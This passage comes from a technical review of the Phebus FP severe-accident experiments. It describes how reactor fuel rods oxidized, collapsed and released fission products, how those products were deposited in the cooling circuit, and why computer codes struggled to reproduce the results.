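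FPT0 was both an experiment and a trial of the facility. It used fresh fuel, which had built up very few fission products. The test released about 150 grams of material, almost all of it from the control rod and structures, and only about 16.5 milligrams of fission products. FPT1 repeated the test with used fuel and released 195 grams, about 40% of which was fission products. Comparing the two tests therefore shows the effect of realistic fission product concentrations, though imperfectly, because for FPT1 the team also raised the power faster and reduced the steam flow, which had been unrealistically high in FPT0.

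FPT2 reproduced the steam shortage that can arise in parts of a damaged core and leave the gas around the fuel rich in hydrogen. The team also injected boric acid, since operators of pressurized water reactors add boron to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction. They made the sump alkaline and let its water evaporate towards the end of the test. Because several conditions differed from those of FPT1, comparing the two tests is not enough to show which condition caused a difference in the results.

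The same difficulty affects FPT3. It was meant to test boron carbide in place of the silver-indium-cadmium rod, and the fuel again had little steam. But the sump returned to pH 5, and the fuel had a lower burnup than in FPT2. Analysts needed computer codes and separate-effect tests to work out which change had caused which result. FPT3 also included a small trial of catalytic recombiners, devices that remove hydrogen by combining it with oxygen. After the release had ended, the team exposed the recombiners to the containment atmosphere for 30 minutes to see whether fission products would disable the catalyst. *Phébus FPT3* (2012), a conference paper on the containment results, reports that they did not.

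FPT4 covered a later stage of the accident, after the rods have collapsed. The experimenters filled the test device with fragments of fuel and oxidized cladding, similar to the rubble at Three Mile Island, and heated them until they melted. They wanted to measure the release of elements that hardly evaporate, including the actinides, the group of heavy elements that contains uranium and plutonium. Filters replaced the circuit and vessel. The team did not irradiate the fuel again in Phebus, so it contained no fresh iodine-131.

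Some of the steam in FPT4 bypassed the debris bed. The calculation in Ederli's *PHEBUS FPT4. First Post Test Calculation on the Debris Bed* (2000) reproduced the measured temperatures up to about 2,200 kelvin (1,900 °C). Above that, it matched them only if some steam was assumed to escape through the insulating sleeve. The post-test analysis in *Fission Product and Actinide Release from the Debris Bed Test PHEBUS FPT4* (2005) attributes the bypass to a blockage of molten material and suggests that the bypass may explain some of the low releases. A low release in FPT4 may therefore be partly due to the steam's path, as well as to the element's low volatility.

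### What the instruments measured and what they missed

The main measuring stations in the circuit were just before the U-tube, at 700 °C, and after it, at 150 °C. Gamma spectrometers at these stations measured the energies of gamma rays from passing material. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the spectrometers could identify iodine or caesium and track its amount over time. Other spectrometers tracked deposits building up in the U-tube and material moving in the vessel.

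Samplers opened at chosen times to collect gas and particles. Some used filters. Others, called impactors, sorted particles by size. They forced the gas around sharp turns, where heavier particles continued straight and hit a plate while lighter ones followed the flow. Samplers in the containment vessel could also separate iodine in particles from gaseous iodine, and distinguish molecular iodine from organic iodine compounds.

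No instrument in the circuit identified chemical compounds directly. A gamma ray from iodine-131 has the same energy whether the atom belongs to caesium iodide, cadmium iodide or hydrogen iodide, although these behave very differently. The team tried to narrow the possibilities with thermal gradient tubes, whose walls cooled gradually from 700 to 150 °C. The temperature at which a vapour condenses depends on the compound, so the position of a deposit helps to identify it. In FPT0 iodine collected mainly at around 420 °C. This temperature matched no single compound, but the deposit could have come from a mixture of several metal iodides. The tubes in FPT1 gave no usable results. Analysts had to infer the compounds from deposition patterns, from tests of how easily the deposits dissolved, and from chemical calculations.

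The stretch just above the bundle also had no instruments to measure the flow or the release as the test progressed. Here the gas cooled from about 1,600 to 700 °C over a short distance, vapours condensed into particles, and the particles began to clump. Later examination of the pipes showed the total deposits but not when they had formed. Jones and colleagues explain that analysts reconstructed the material entering the circuit from downstream measurements and the mass balance, and that the station before the U-tube had not measured every element. An error in this reconstruction carries over into any calculation of what happened next.

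In the FPT1 bundle, heat had destroyed almost all the thermocouples (temperature sensors made of two joined metal wires) on the fuel, cladding and control rod by about 3.3 hours, before most of the melting. Analysts had to estimate later fuel temperatures from sensors in the insulating sleeve and from calculations.

The vessel data also had gaps. The measurements could not distinguish particles that settled from those that drifted towards the condensers with the condensing steam. The atmosphere in FPT0 and FPT1 was fairly dry, so these tests don't show how particles behave in very humid air, where those that absorb water grow and fall faster. Staff could not measure this absorption afterwards because of how they had collected and transported the samples.

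The thermocouples also contaminated the experiment. Their protective sheaths contained rhenium, which is not found in power reactor cores, and large amounts of it entered the circuit as the bundle melted. *Phébus FPT3* lists rhenium and tungsten, another instrument material, among the main contributors to the aerosol mass in the containment. The extra particles give vapours more surface on which to condense, and rhenium may also have taken part in the chemistry. Calculations suggest that it can bind caesium when there is too little molybdenum to do so, which leaves less caesium to combine with iodine. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against this having happened. Modellers therefore have to include rhenium when they simulate a Phebus test, but not when they simulate a reactor accident.

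## How the fuel melted and what it released

### The oxidation runaway

In the four bundle tests, the cladding's reaction with steam caused the worst of the early damage. De Luze, Haste and colleagues (2013) report in *Early phase fuel degradation in Phebus FP* that the runaway phase of this reaction produced 70 to 80% of all the hydrogen in the tests. It also raised local temperatures far above what heat from the driver core could have produced.

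Zirconium reacts with steam according to the equation Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂. A kilogram of zirconium, about 11 moles, consumes 22 moles of steam (about 395 grams) and yields 22 moles of hydrogen (44 grams). The reaction also releases about 7 megajoules, as much heat as a 2-kilowatt heater gives off in an hour. In FPT1, steam entered the bundle at 2.2 grams per second, enough to oxidize a kilogram of zirconium in three minutes. At that rate the reaction would give off about 40 kilowatts of heat and a quarter of a gram of hydrogen per second. The steam supply limited the reaction to this rate, however hot the metal became. Consistent with this limit, De Luze and colleagues found higher peak hydrogen flows in the tests with more steam.

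When steam is plentiful, the oxide itself slows the reaction, since oxygen has to diffuse through it to reach the metal. Haste, Barrachin and colleagues (2019), in *CoreSOAR Core Degradation SOAR Update*, a European review of core melt research, describe this growth as parabolic. The thickness *δ* of a dense oxide layer after time *t* follows

δ² = kt

so a layer takes four times as long to become twice as thick. But *k* rises steeply with temperature, so in a runaway the thickening oxide can no longer hold the reaction back.

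The cladding alloy melts at about 1,760 °C, but its oxide stays solid to a much higher temperature, so a rod can contain liquid metal trapped between the fuel and a solid oxide shell. Clément and Zeyen explain that the rapid oxidation stops when the shell can no longer hold this liquid, which then runs down the rod. Computer codes modelled the shell's failure with a simple rule based on its temperature and thickness.

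The rule gave poor results for FPT0. During the runaway, hydrogen formed faster, and the temperature rose faster and further, than analysts had calculated beforehand. The discrepancy remained when they repeated the calculation with the conditions measured in the test, so the fault lay in the models. Presumably the models had the shell failing too early, which cut the reaction short. Analysts revised the rule, and the codes then reproduced the hydrogen production in FPT0, FPT1 and FPT2. This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the analysts already had Phebus data when they revised the rule.

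In *Core Degradation Paradigm*, IRSN specialists Barrachin and Fichot (2020) later criticized such rules in general. They wrote that most codes assume the shell fails at a set temperature, between 2,100 and 2,300 °C, or at a set oxide thickness. In laboratory tests, however, the point of failure also depended on how fast the rod was heating up. The point of failure affects the rest of the accident. A shell that fails early, with an oxide layer of perhaps 140 micrometres, tends to release metal that flows down gradually. With a layer of 425 micrometres, the rod is more likely to stand for longer and then collapse as solid rubble.

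### Why the rods collapsed below their melting point

The rods turned into a molten pool far below the melting point of their fuel. Estimates of this temperature have shifted slightly over the years. Barrachin, De Luze and colleagues (2013), in *Late phase fuel degradation in the Phebus FP tests*, found that the rods lost their shape in the same temperature range in every test, despite different conditions. The table compares the estimates with the melting points and with results from VERCORS, the French furnace tests on small samples of used fuel.

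| Material or test | Temperature (K) | Temperature (°C, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uranium dioxide melts | 3,100 | 2,830 |
| Lowest-melting mixture of uranium and zirconium dioxides | 2,800 | 2,530 |
| Phebus collapse, Clément and Zeyen | 2,600 ± 200 | 2,330 |
| Phebus collapse, Haste and colleagues | 2,500 ± 200 | 2,230 |
| VERCORS collapse, hydrogen-rich gas | 2,500 | 2,230 |
| VERCORS collapse, steam-rich gas | 2,300 | 2,030 |

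The two Phebus estimates overlap so much that the revision makes little practical difference. Mixing with oxidized cladding can account for about 300 degrees of the gap between the temperature at which the fuel collapsed and the melting point of pure fuel. Specialists have proposed several explanations for the remaining 200 to 300 degrees.

One explanation for the collapse is that molten cladding dissolves the fuel. In Russian tests, experimenters put zirconium metal in a uranium dioxide crucible, stood a zirconium oxide rod in the metal and heated everything to between 2,000 and 2,200 °C. The liquid metal dissolved both oxides. Barrachin and colleagues found this kind of reaction in the FPT2 bundle, where the fuel had also reacted with oxides from stainless steel. Haste and colleagues report that the molten pool in FPT1 contained about 52 uranium atoms and 44 zirconium atoms in every 100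 metal atoms. The fuel and cladding had clearly mixed thoroughly, but the pool was fully oxidized by the time it froze, so its composition does not show how the collapse began.

Another explanation is that uranium dioxide can absorb extra oxygen from steam, which lowers its melting point. VERCORS provides the best evidence for this, because its samples contained no steel or control rod metal and their cladding had completely oxidized before the tests reached their highest temperatures. The samples still collapsed early, and one in steam collapsed at a temperature about 200 degrees lower than two samples of similar fuel in hydrogen-rich gas.

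Clément and Zeyen also suggested that the fuel swells and breaks up, which could help other materials react with it. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe found that molten cladding dissolves used fuel much faster than fresh fuel, because cracks and gas pores expose more of the used fuel's surface. But the almost fresh fuel of FPT0 collapsed in the same temperature range as the used fuel of FPT1, and the VERCORS samples collapsed at similar temperatures for burnups from 47 to 70 gigawatt-days per tonne. Irradiation may speed up the damage without changing the collapse temperature much.

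Barrachin and Fichot rule out metallic steel and control rod metals as important causes because these metals do not lower the melting points of the oxides. Oxidized steel can lower them considerably, but a pressurized water reactor core contains too little of it for a large effect. They give more weight to partly oxidized cladding metal. FPT0 produced more of this than FPT2, and its rods collapsed at 2,570 K, compared with 2,650 K in FPT2. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the uncertainty of 200 degrees.

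The most likely explanation therefore combines dissolution by cladding metal with oxidation of the fuel, in proportions that vary with the steam supply. Many analysts set the fuel's melting point at about 2,500 K, which reproduces the final state of the Phebus bundles. Barrachin and Fichot argue against using this value in reactor calculations, because the right value depends on the course of the accident. In a calculation of the Three Mile Island accident with ASTEC, a code whose development IRSN leads, the assumed melting point had a significant effect on hydrogen production. With a higher melting point, the rods stood longer and their cladding continued to react with steam.

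The extent of melting varied from test to test. About 50% of the fuel liquefied in FPT0 and 20% in FPT1, according to Lewis, Dickson and Iglesias (2008) in *Overview of Experimental Programs on Core Melt Progression and Fission Product Release*. After FPT1, the bundle had a void halfway up where the rods had been, with the solidified melt pool beneath it, according to *EPMA of Melted UO2 Fuel Rods Irradiated to a Burn-up*.

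### What escaped from the fuel

Fission products such as caesium have to diffuse out of microscopic grains of uranium dioxide before they can leave the fuel. Gauntt (2010), in *Synthesis of VERCORS and Phebus Data in Severe Accident Codes and Applications*, uses a model, named after Booth, that treats each grain as a sphere of radius *a*. Until about three-quarters has gone, the fraction released after time *t* is approximately

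f = 6√(Dt / πa²) − 3Dt / a²

where *D* = *D*₀ exp(−*Q*/*RT*) measures how fast the atoms diffuse at absolute temperature *T*, and *R* is the gas constant. Gauntt's preferred values are 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for *D*₀, 381 kilojoules per mole for *Q* and 6 micrometres for *a*. With these, a grain loses about 32% of its caesium in an hour at 1,730 °C. At 2,130 °C, for which the model has a second formula, it loses more than 99%. Most of the caesium in the hottest fuel would therefore have escaped before the rods collapsed.

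Diffusion alone does not explain every result. In FPT0, volatile fission products escaped too early for diffusion to be the cause, and Clément and Zeyen could explain this only by assuming that molten cladding was already dissolving the fuel and freeing the atoms inside. In FPT2, a lot of caesium escaped while steam was scarce. In the second part of *Fuel and fission product behaviour in early phases of a severe accident*, Dubourg, Barrachin and colleagues (2014) attribute this to the temperature and oxygen conditions at that stage rather than to the fuel's burnup, which was fairly low.

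The next table compares total releases in Phebus with those in two furnace tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, as percentages of the amount in the fuel. The Oak Ridge tests heated short lengths of used fuel from BR3, the Belgian reactor that also supplied Phebus, to about 2,430 °C, one in steam and the other in hydrogen. Gauntt gives the Oak Ridge results, and the upper limits for FPT1 come from Gauntt's graphs. Lewis and colleagues give the range for volatile elements.

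| Element | Oak Ridge, steam | Oak Ridge, hydrogen | FPT1 | FPT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton, xenon | 100 (krypton) | 100 (krypton) | 70–80 | Nearly complete |
| Caesium | 100 | 100 | 70–80 | Nearly complete |
| Iodine | 80 | 70 | 70–80 | Nearly complete |
| Tellurium | 99 | 82 | Extensive | Significant |
| Molybdenum | 77 | 2 | Under 60 | Significant |
| Barium | 30 | 76 | Under 3.5 | More than FPT1 |
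| Ruthenium | 5 | 0 | Under 1.4 | Similar to FPT1 |
| Uranium | 0 | 0 | Under 0.2 | Similar fraction to the lanthanides |

For FPT0, Lewis and colleagues put the volatile release above 80%. *Fission Product and Actinide Release from the Debris Bed Test PHEBUS FPT4* reports that releases of noble gases, caesium and iodine in FPT2 were comparable to those in FPT1 and FPT4. "Nearly complete" is therefore a loose description of the release in the bundle tests, where up to about a fifth of the volatile material stayed behind, probably in the cooler parts of the fuel.

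Barium shows the largest difference between the furnace tests and the bundles. Gauntt suggests that it was less volatile in the bundles because they contained plenty of unoxidized zirconium, whereas the cladding in small samples oxidized more completely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Oak Ridge test in hydrogen gave the highest barium release of all, even though there was no steam to oxidize its cladding. The other suspected cause of the lower release in the bundles is iron from molten steel, which was absent from the small samples. FPT4 fits either explanation, since its debris bed contained oxidized cladding and no control rod, and it released more barium than FPT1.

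In the Phebus tests, the NRC reports, the cladding did not hold back much tellurium, and significant amounts reached the containment vessel. Analysts had reason to expect much of it to stay in a damaged core, because metallic cladding in the Oak Ridge tests held tellurium back until the metal had almost completely oxidized. One Oak Ridge sample heated to 2,000 °C lost 59% of its caesium but only about 0.3% of its tellurium. The runaway in Phebus probably explains the difference between the tests, because it had used up so much of the metal before the fuel collapsed. The Phebus finding tends to increase the calculated source term.

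In the Oak Ridge tests, molybdenum escaped much more readily in steam than in hydrogen because it forms volatile oxides. In FPT2, some of it stayed trapped in tiny metallic particles in the fuel during the steam shortage and escaped towards the end. Molybdenum combines with caesium on the way out of the core, so its release affects caesium too.

### The metals in the control rod

Three of the bundles had a control rod of silver, indium and cadmium in a stainless steel tube, which stood inside a zirconium alloy guide tube. The absorber metal melts at about 800 °C but does not react with the steel around it. The rod fails later, at 1,250 to 1,450 °C. Haste and colleagues explain that bending brings the steel into contact with the guide tube, and the two form a mixture that melts at a lower temperature than either. Cadmium then escapes in sudden bursts, followed by indium and silver.

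The effect of this melt on the surrounding fuel is less certain. In German laboratory tests, control rod melts readily damaged neighbouring rods and liquefied their cladding. The liquefied cladding began to dissolve the fuel more than 1,000 degrees below the fuel's melting point. However, Barrachin and Fichot found that silver, indium, cadmium and steel had no significant effect on fuel degradation in Phebus, and they consider this consistent with Three Mile Island. Both findings can be right if the melt makes rods fail earlier in places but has little effect on the temperature at which the whole bundle collapses.

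The metals matter more after they leave the bundle, because they contribute more to the aerosol mass than any other group of materials, and because silver and cadmium react with iodine. Clément and Zeyen noted that several codes calculated the silver release poorly. The basic processes were well understood, but the models did not link the release closely enough to how the rod broke down.

### The debris bed of FPT4

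The main result of FPT4 was that little of the least volatile elements escaped as vapour. The lanthanides, metals such as cerium and lanthanum, left the bed in about the same proportion as the elements of the fuel. If they had evaporated separately, each would have escaped in proportion to its own volatility. According to the post-test analysis, the deposits above the bed therefore came from fuel particles carried there by the gas.

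The distribution of ruthenium, by contrast, suggests that it did evaporate but condensed again almost immediately within the fuelled section, so little of it escaped. Considerable movement can therefore occur inside the core even when the total release is low, and a change in conditions, such as air entering, could release more.

The experimenters also reheated samples of the deposits from above the bed to temperatures of up to 1,000 °C in steam, in hydrogen mixed with nitrogen, and in steam mixed with hydrogen. Much of the caesium evaporated again in all three gases, at different speeds. In pure steam, small amounts of fuel evaporated too. A deposit in a hot part of a reactor may therefore release radioactive material hours later.

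The low releases are harder to interpret because steam bypassed the bed of fuel fragments. Clément and Zeyen report that calculations reproduced the bed's change into a molten pool if the fuel was assumed to swell, closing gaps between the fragments and diverting the gas. FPT4 is therefore evidence that a partly blocked bed releases only small amounts of lanthanides and actinides, but it is weaker evidence about a bed through which steam flows freely.

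### Boron carbide and the BECARRE tests

FPT3 replaced the silver, indium and cadmium with boron carbide, a ceramic that also burns in steam. In one of its possible reactions,

B₄C + 7 H₂O → 2 B₂O₃ + CO + 7 H₂

Hidaka calculates in *Effect of B4C Absorber Material on Melt Progression and Chemical Forms* that boron carbide reacting with steam gives off three to four times as much heat as the same mass of zirconium, and six to seven times as much hydrogen. Haste and colleagues report that 1% boron carbide by weight is also enough to melt stainless steel completely at more than 200 degrees below its normal melting point.

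Boron carbide can also produce methane, which particularly concerned researchers because it might react with iodine to form methyl iodide, a gas that filters trap poorly. De Luze and colleagues report that FPT3 produced carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and extra hydrogen, but no methane above the detection limit. But boron did affect the fuel. Barrachin and Fichot report that boron oxide can spread to neighbouring rods and form low-melting mixtures with their oxides, as it did in FPT3.

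Models of boron carbide oxidation could not explain the FPT3 results well enough, so IRSN studied the material separately in the BECARRE tests between 2005 and 2010. The experimenters first oxidized boron carbide pellets in steam at 1,200 to 1,800 °C, then mixtures of boron carbide and molten steel, and finally 60-centimetre sections of control rod. Temperature and steam pressure strongly affected how fast the pellets oxidized.

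In the rod sections, much of the boron carbide never came into contact with steam. The oxide layer on the guide tube was very protective and delayed the tube's failure. Melt ran down between the pellets and the steel tube and froze lower down, which Hidaka reports also limited oxidation. The reaction therefore produced much less extra hydrogen than the maximum given by its equation. However, the melts contained up to 20% boron by weight and could damage nearby fuel rods.

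BECARRE also produced almost no methane. Like FPT3, it ran at about 2 bar, and equilibrium calculations indicate that at temperatures over 1,230 °C, methane forms readily only above about 100 bar. The two sets of results suggest that little methane would form in a low-pressure accident, but they do not rule it out in a reactor whose cooling circuit is still at high pressure. Methane might also form further along the circuit, where carbon monoxide and hydrogen cool together.

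### Air and the MOZART tests

None of the Phebus tests exposed fuel to air. According to the NRC, MOZART, another part of the International Source Term Programme, investigated how air reacts with zirconium alloy cladding. Haste and colleagues summarize experiments on this reaction in which IRSN heated two common cladding alloys in air at 600 to 1,200 °C and recorded how their weight changed.

In air, the cladding at first oxidized much as it does in steam, forming a dense oxide layer that slowed the reaction. Later, nitrogen from the air sped it up. Nitrogen forms zirconium nitride beneath the oxide, and when oxygen converts the nitride to oxide, the layer becomes porous and no longer protects the metal. Samples that had first reacted with nitrogen at 1,100 °C oxidized quickly in air even at 600 °C.

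If the cladding already had a compact oxide layer, grown in conditions like those of reactor water, the damage was considerably slower, while a layer grown in oxygen or steam at 500 °C encouraged porous oxide to form. Laboratory samples with the wrong initial oxide could therefore mislead researchers about how used fuel would behave.

### What codes still calculate poorly

The results of different codes now agree fairly well until the core loses its shape. Barrachin and Fichot cite exercises on FPT1 and Three Mile Island in which codes gave similar totals for hydrogen and molten material, with much less scatter than 25 years earlier. Once the core has lost its shape, the results diverge. For the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, where the core melted in 2011, estimates ranged from 300 to 1,000 kilograms for the hydrogen produced and from 2,000 to 3,000 °C for the highest temperature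 in the vessel.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the codes represent the collapse. ASTEC and the industry code MAAP mainly represent it as molten material flowing down gradually. The material forms a compact mass that steam largely bypasses, so it oxidizes less and becomes hotter. MELCOR, the NRC's code, mainly represents it as rods collapsing into a porous bed of solid debris. Steam can pass through this bed, which stays cooler but oxidizes more. The Phebus experiments do not show which representation is right for a whole core, where both kinds of collapse could occur in different places.

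Barrachin and Fichot list several other gaps: how material moves before the fuel melts, how easily gas passes through the debris, how strong the crust beneath a molten pool is, and how the structures supporting the core fail. Most experiments of the past two decades have used the geometry of pressurized water reactors. Boiling water reactors, such as those at Fukushima, contain more steel as well as boron carbide, and both can make the fuel melt earlier.

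New fuel claddings add to the uncertainty because few experiments have tested them in core melt conditions. Manufacturers are developing them to resist oxidation better than ordinary zirconium alloys. One type, an alloy of iron, chromium and aluminium, would produce large amounts of iron oxide once it oxidised, and iron oxide strongly lowers the melting point of uranium dioxide.

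## How the released material travelled through the cooling circuit

The gas from the bundle cooled in two steep steps, from about 1,600 °C to 700 °C in the vertical pipe above the fuel and from 700 °C to 150 °C in the rising leg of the U-tube that modelled the steam generator. Clément and Zeyen report that the significant deposits formed in these two places.

### From vapour to particles

Most elements left the hottest part of the bundle as vapour. A gas can hold only a limited amount of any vapour, and the limit falls sharply as the gas cools. The excess then condenses on a wall, on existing particles or into new particles. Above the Phebus bundle, this happened within about 4 metres of pipe. The new particles were tiny, but they collided and stuck together (agglomeration). Doubling the number of particles makes collisions four times as frequent, so the clumps grew fastest in the dense stream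 near the fuel.

In FPT1, half the aerosol mass was in particles larger than about 1.5 to 2 micrometres before the U-tube and larger than 3 micrometres after it. The particles were clumps of smaller ones, and the NRC found that a typical clump contained control rod and structural metals, oxides from the fuel and cladding, and fission products. Codes can therefore treat the aerosol as a single kind of particle without much error. Iodine, cadmium and some of the caesium need separate treatment because they were still vapours at 700 °C.

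### Where the elements settled

The table gives FPT1 results from Jones and colleagues. The second column shows how much of each element's release settled in the pipe just above the bundle. The third shows how much of what entered the U-tube stayed there.

| Element | Settled above the bundle (%) | Retained in the U-tube (%) | Form at 700 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 3 | 24 (19 in another evaluation) | Gas |
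| Caesium | 30 | 20 | Gas and particles |
| Molybdenum | About 40 | About the same as iodine | Uncertain |
| Rhenium | About 40 | 16 | Particles |
| Silver | About 50 | 16 | Particles |

The less volatile an element was, the more of it settled in the first zone. Very little iodine settled there, and about 64% of the bundle's iodine reached the containment vessel. Clément and Zeyen say that cadmium also barely deposited in the hot part of the circuit, although Jones and colleagues list its deposits above the FPT1 bundle as unmeasured.

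About half of the material that settled in the circuit did so before the U-tube. The designers had wanted the hot section to deliver an undistorted sample to the steam generator, so these deposits complicated the analysis. The horizontal line worked better and retained very little of most elements, but in FPT0 it retained 4.5% of the released caesium, probably because the caesium diffused into the oxide layer on the pipe wall and reacted with it.

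### Why particles drift towards cold walls

Particles in a cooling gas drift from hot regions to cold ones, because gas molecules on the hot side strike them harder than those on the cold side. This drift is called thermophoresis. In the U-tube it accounted for more than 90% of the calculated aerosol deposition. The drift speed *v* towards the wall is

v = K (ν/T) (dT/dy)

where *ν* is the kinematic viscosity of the gas (its viscosity divided by its density), *T* is its absolute temperature, and *dT/dy* is the rise in gas temperature per metre of distance from the wall. *K* is a number without units that depends on the particle's size and on how well it conducts heat. At the entrance to the U-tube the gas was 550 degrees hotter than the wall. The drift speed there would have been roughly a centimetre per second, while the gas rushed past at about 16 metres per second.

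The temperature gradient that drives particles to the wall also drives the loss of heat from the gas. If the gas is well mixed across the tube, combining the two effects gives the fraction *f* of particles that gets through:

f = (T_out / T_in)^(K·Pr)

*Pr* is the Prandtl number, the ratio of how quickly momentum spreads through the gas to how quickly heat does. For steam it is close to 1. If the gas cools fully, the result doesn't depend on the length of the tube or the speed of the flow. In the U-tube, the gas cooled from 973 to 423 kelvin. With *K·Pr* at about 0.43, a plausible value for particles of this size, 70% of the particles would get through and the rest would stick.

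A reactor's steam generator has much longer tubes than the one in the tests, but thermophoresis should trap about the same share of the aerosol if the walls are cold and the gas enters at a similar temperature.

### The steam generator as a trap

On the programme's original question, Jones and colleagues conclude that a steam generator with cold tubes would cut the amount of material reaching the containment by only 15 to 30%, which they do not consider very significant for safety.

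The deposits were also loosely attached. When the team purged the circuit with gas after FPT0, about 25% of the material in the U-tube blew off, although the flow was no faster than during the test. Sudden changes in flow are likely in a damaged reactor and could have the same effect. Jones and colleagues therefore advise against trying to manage an accident by trapping more material in the tubes.

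Caesium could also leave the walls by evaporating again. After the operators shut down the driver core in FPT1, the bundle stopped releasing material, but about 25% of the caesium deposited in the hot part of the circuit moved on towards the steam generator. No other fission product moved with it, so it had probably evaporated, most likely as caesium hydroxide. Late in the same test, more caesium left the U-tube than entered it. Laboratory tests on samples from the walls confirmed that caesium came off easily when the composition of the gas changed.

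Evaporation of deposits could matter more in a reactor than in Phebus. A European project described on CORDIS was prompted by concern that early deposits might heat up later in an accident, when the containment might already have failed. The heat could come from hot gas, radiation from the molten core or the deposits' own decay. Obada (2017) studied caesium iodide and silver iodide deposits on reactor steels and a nickel alloy at up to 750 °C. The surrounding gas strongly affected how much caesium and iodine evaporated and their chemical form. A code that treats deposits as permanently trapped can therefore miss a late release.

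### Half the expected deposits

Codes calculated that the U-tube would retain about 30% of the aerosol, as in the estimate above. The measured figure was about 15%. The discrepancy puzzled analysts because they knew the tube's dimensions, the temperatures and the particle sizes, and experimenters had already tested the deposition models many times.

Kissane and Drosik (2006), in *Interpretation of Fission-product Transport Behaviour in the Phebus FPT0 and FPT1 tests*, analysed both experiments with ASTEC. According to Jones and colleagues, they considered rough walls, irregular particles and the large temperature difference between gas and wall, and concluded that some deposits must have come loose during the tests, a process called resuspension. Most particles torn from the hot rising leg would have left the tube, because the gas in the falling leg was already too cool for thermophoresis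 to recapture many of them.

The purge of FPT0 showed that such deposits could come loose. They were dry and fluffy. The bends in the circuit held almost none, although several codes calculated that particles would hit the wall there and stick. But resuspension models based on earlier experiments indicate that the flow was too slow to lift the deposits. Analysts have suggested that pressure pulses from the collapsing bundle, or vibration, provided the extra force.

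Another objection, that liquid caesium hydroxide would have glued the FPT1 deposits together, is weak because the tube wall was at 150 °C, well below the compound's melting point, which Jones and colleagues give as 342 °C. The deposits also probably contained little hydroxide.

Resuspension may not fully explain the discrepancy. The University of Pisa used the ECART code to model the FPT1 aerosol as several components instead of one, and calculated a retention of 17%, against a measured 14%. Calculations that modelled the flow in two dimensions also came closer to the measurements, especially for FPT0. If either approach is right, part of the error comes from calculating how much aerosol initially settles. In 2015 Jones and colleagues still regarded the discrepancy as unresolved.

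Above the bundle, by contrast, the codes calculated too little deposition, often about half the measured amount. Clément and Zeyen attribute this largely to the flow being so close to the bundle that it had not yet settled into a steady pattern, which made temperature differences near the wall steeper than the codes assumed. They add that ASTEC's circuit module calculated total retention in the circuit well, which means that its two errors partly cancelled. The errors might not cancel in a reactor with pipes of different lengths and temperatures.

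The pipe walls captured less tellurium than expected. Chemical calculations indicated that tellurium would combine with tin from the cladding alloy to form tin telluride, a vapour that reacts readily with the nickel alloy of the pipes. Other elements may have reacted with the tellurium first, or a layer of oxide or earlier deposits may have protected the metal. Many analysts switched off the wall reaction in their codes, which improved agreement with Phebus but did not explain the result.

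### Caesium, molybdenum and iodine

Analysts had long assumed that iodine in the circuit would combine with caesium, which is much more abundant, and that the remaining caesium would travel as hydroxide. The first reaction can be written as

CsOH + HI → CsI + H₂O

Caesium iodide is solid in a cold pipe and dissolves readily in water. If nearly all the iodine takes this form, almost none reaches the containment as a gas.

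In Phebus, much of the caesium settled above the bundle, where the walls were at 700 °C. Caesium hydroxide would have stayed a vapour at that temperature. Calculations pointed to caesium molybdate, which is solid at 700 °C:

2 CsOH + MoO₃ → Cs₂MoO₄ + H₂O

One molybdenum atom binds two caesium atoms to form caesium molybdate. Over all of FPT1, almost equal numbers of molybdenum and caesium atoms reached the station before the U-tube, so there was about twice as much molybdenum as needed to bind all the caesium. But molybdenum left the fuel somewhat later than caesium, so some caesium hydroxide probably formed early on. The NRC now regards molybdate as the main form in which caesium leaves overheated fuel, and attributes the hydroxide that reaches the containment to molybdate deposits evaporating in hot steam.

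Once molybdenum had taken the caesium, the iodine had to find other partners. In FPT0 and FPT1 the control rod supplied plenty of cadmium and silver, and the cadmium could react as follows:

Cd + 2 HI → CdI₂ + H₂

Cadmium iodide boils at 742 °C, so much of it would still be a vapour when it entered the U-tube and would condense as the gas cooled. Iodine and cadmium both settled heavily near the tube's entrance, which is the pattern a condensing vapour would leave. The NRC considers cadmium iodide a more common form of particulate iodine than caesium iodide in the tests with silver-indium-cadmium rods.

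Iodine that did not react with metal could remain a gas, such as hydrogen iodide or molecular iodine. In FPT0, gas made up about a third of the iodine 3.8 hours into the test, but only about 2% in the later phases. In FPT1, the share fell from about 4% at 3.2 hours to roughly 0.1% at 4.8 hours. The gaseous share was highest early on, when the control rod had released relatively little metal. Even a small share matters because, if the containment leaked early or had never closed, gaseous iodine would dominate the release apart from the noble gases.

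The evidence for this chemistry is indirect, and it leaves some results unexplained, such as why the U-tube retained so much molybdenum in FPT1.

### FPT3 and the missing control metals

FPT3 provided the strongest test of the theory that cadmium and silver had captured iodine in the earlier tests, because its boron carbide rod contained no silver, indium or cadmium. *Phébus FPT3* reports that most of the iodine in the containment atmosphere was gaseous until the team isolated the vessel from the circuit, as expected if the theory is right.

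The shortage of steam in FPT3 was probably not the main cause of its larger share of gaseous iodine. FPT2 was also short of steam and had boric acid in its gas, but with its silver-indium-cadmium rod, only a small share of its iodine was gaseous. According to Girault, Bosland and colleagues (2010), most of the caesium in FPT2 first formed borates and then, once molybdenum began to escape in quantity, molybdates. They also calculated a small amount of hydrogen iodide, which depended strongly on when the cadmium escaped.

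FPT3 had boron but no cadmium or silver, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Boron, like molybdenum, can take caesium away from iodine, and an oxidizing boron carbide rod can supply a lot of boron. The two effects would reinforce each other, because boron and molybdenum would remove the caesium and there would be no cadmium or silver to capture the iodine.

### Why the codes failed on gaseous iodine

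Codes such as MELCOR and MAAP originally used fixed chemistry, assigning each element a compound that it kept throughout the circuit. A code that assigns all the iodine to caesium iodide at the start cannot produce hydrogen iodide when cadmium runs short. Users can change the assignments to fit an experiment. Analysts at Pisa made MELCOR treat cadmium as a vapour instead of a solid oxide, and those at the Polytechnic University of Madrid made MELCOR form caesium molybdate. Such changes improve the calculation for a known test, but an analyst studying a new accident does not know which compounds to choose.

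Codes with dynamic chemistry, including ASTEC, ECART and the circuit code VICTORIA, recalculate the compounds at each point from the temperature and the elements present. They normally assume chemical equilibrium, meaning that every reaction has gone as far as it can. ASTEC reproduced much of the caesium and iodine behaviour this way, but in ISP-46, the international comparison of FPT1 calculations, no code reproduced the gaseous iodine at the circuit outlet.

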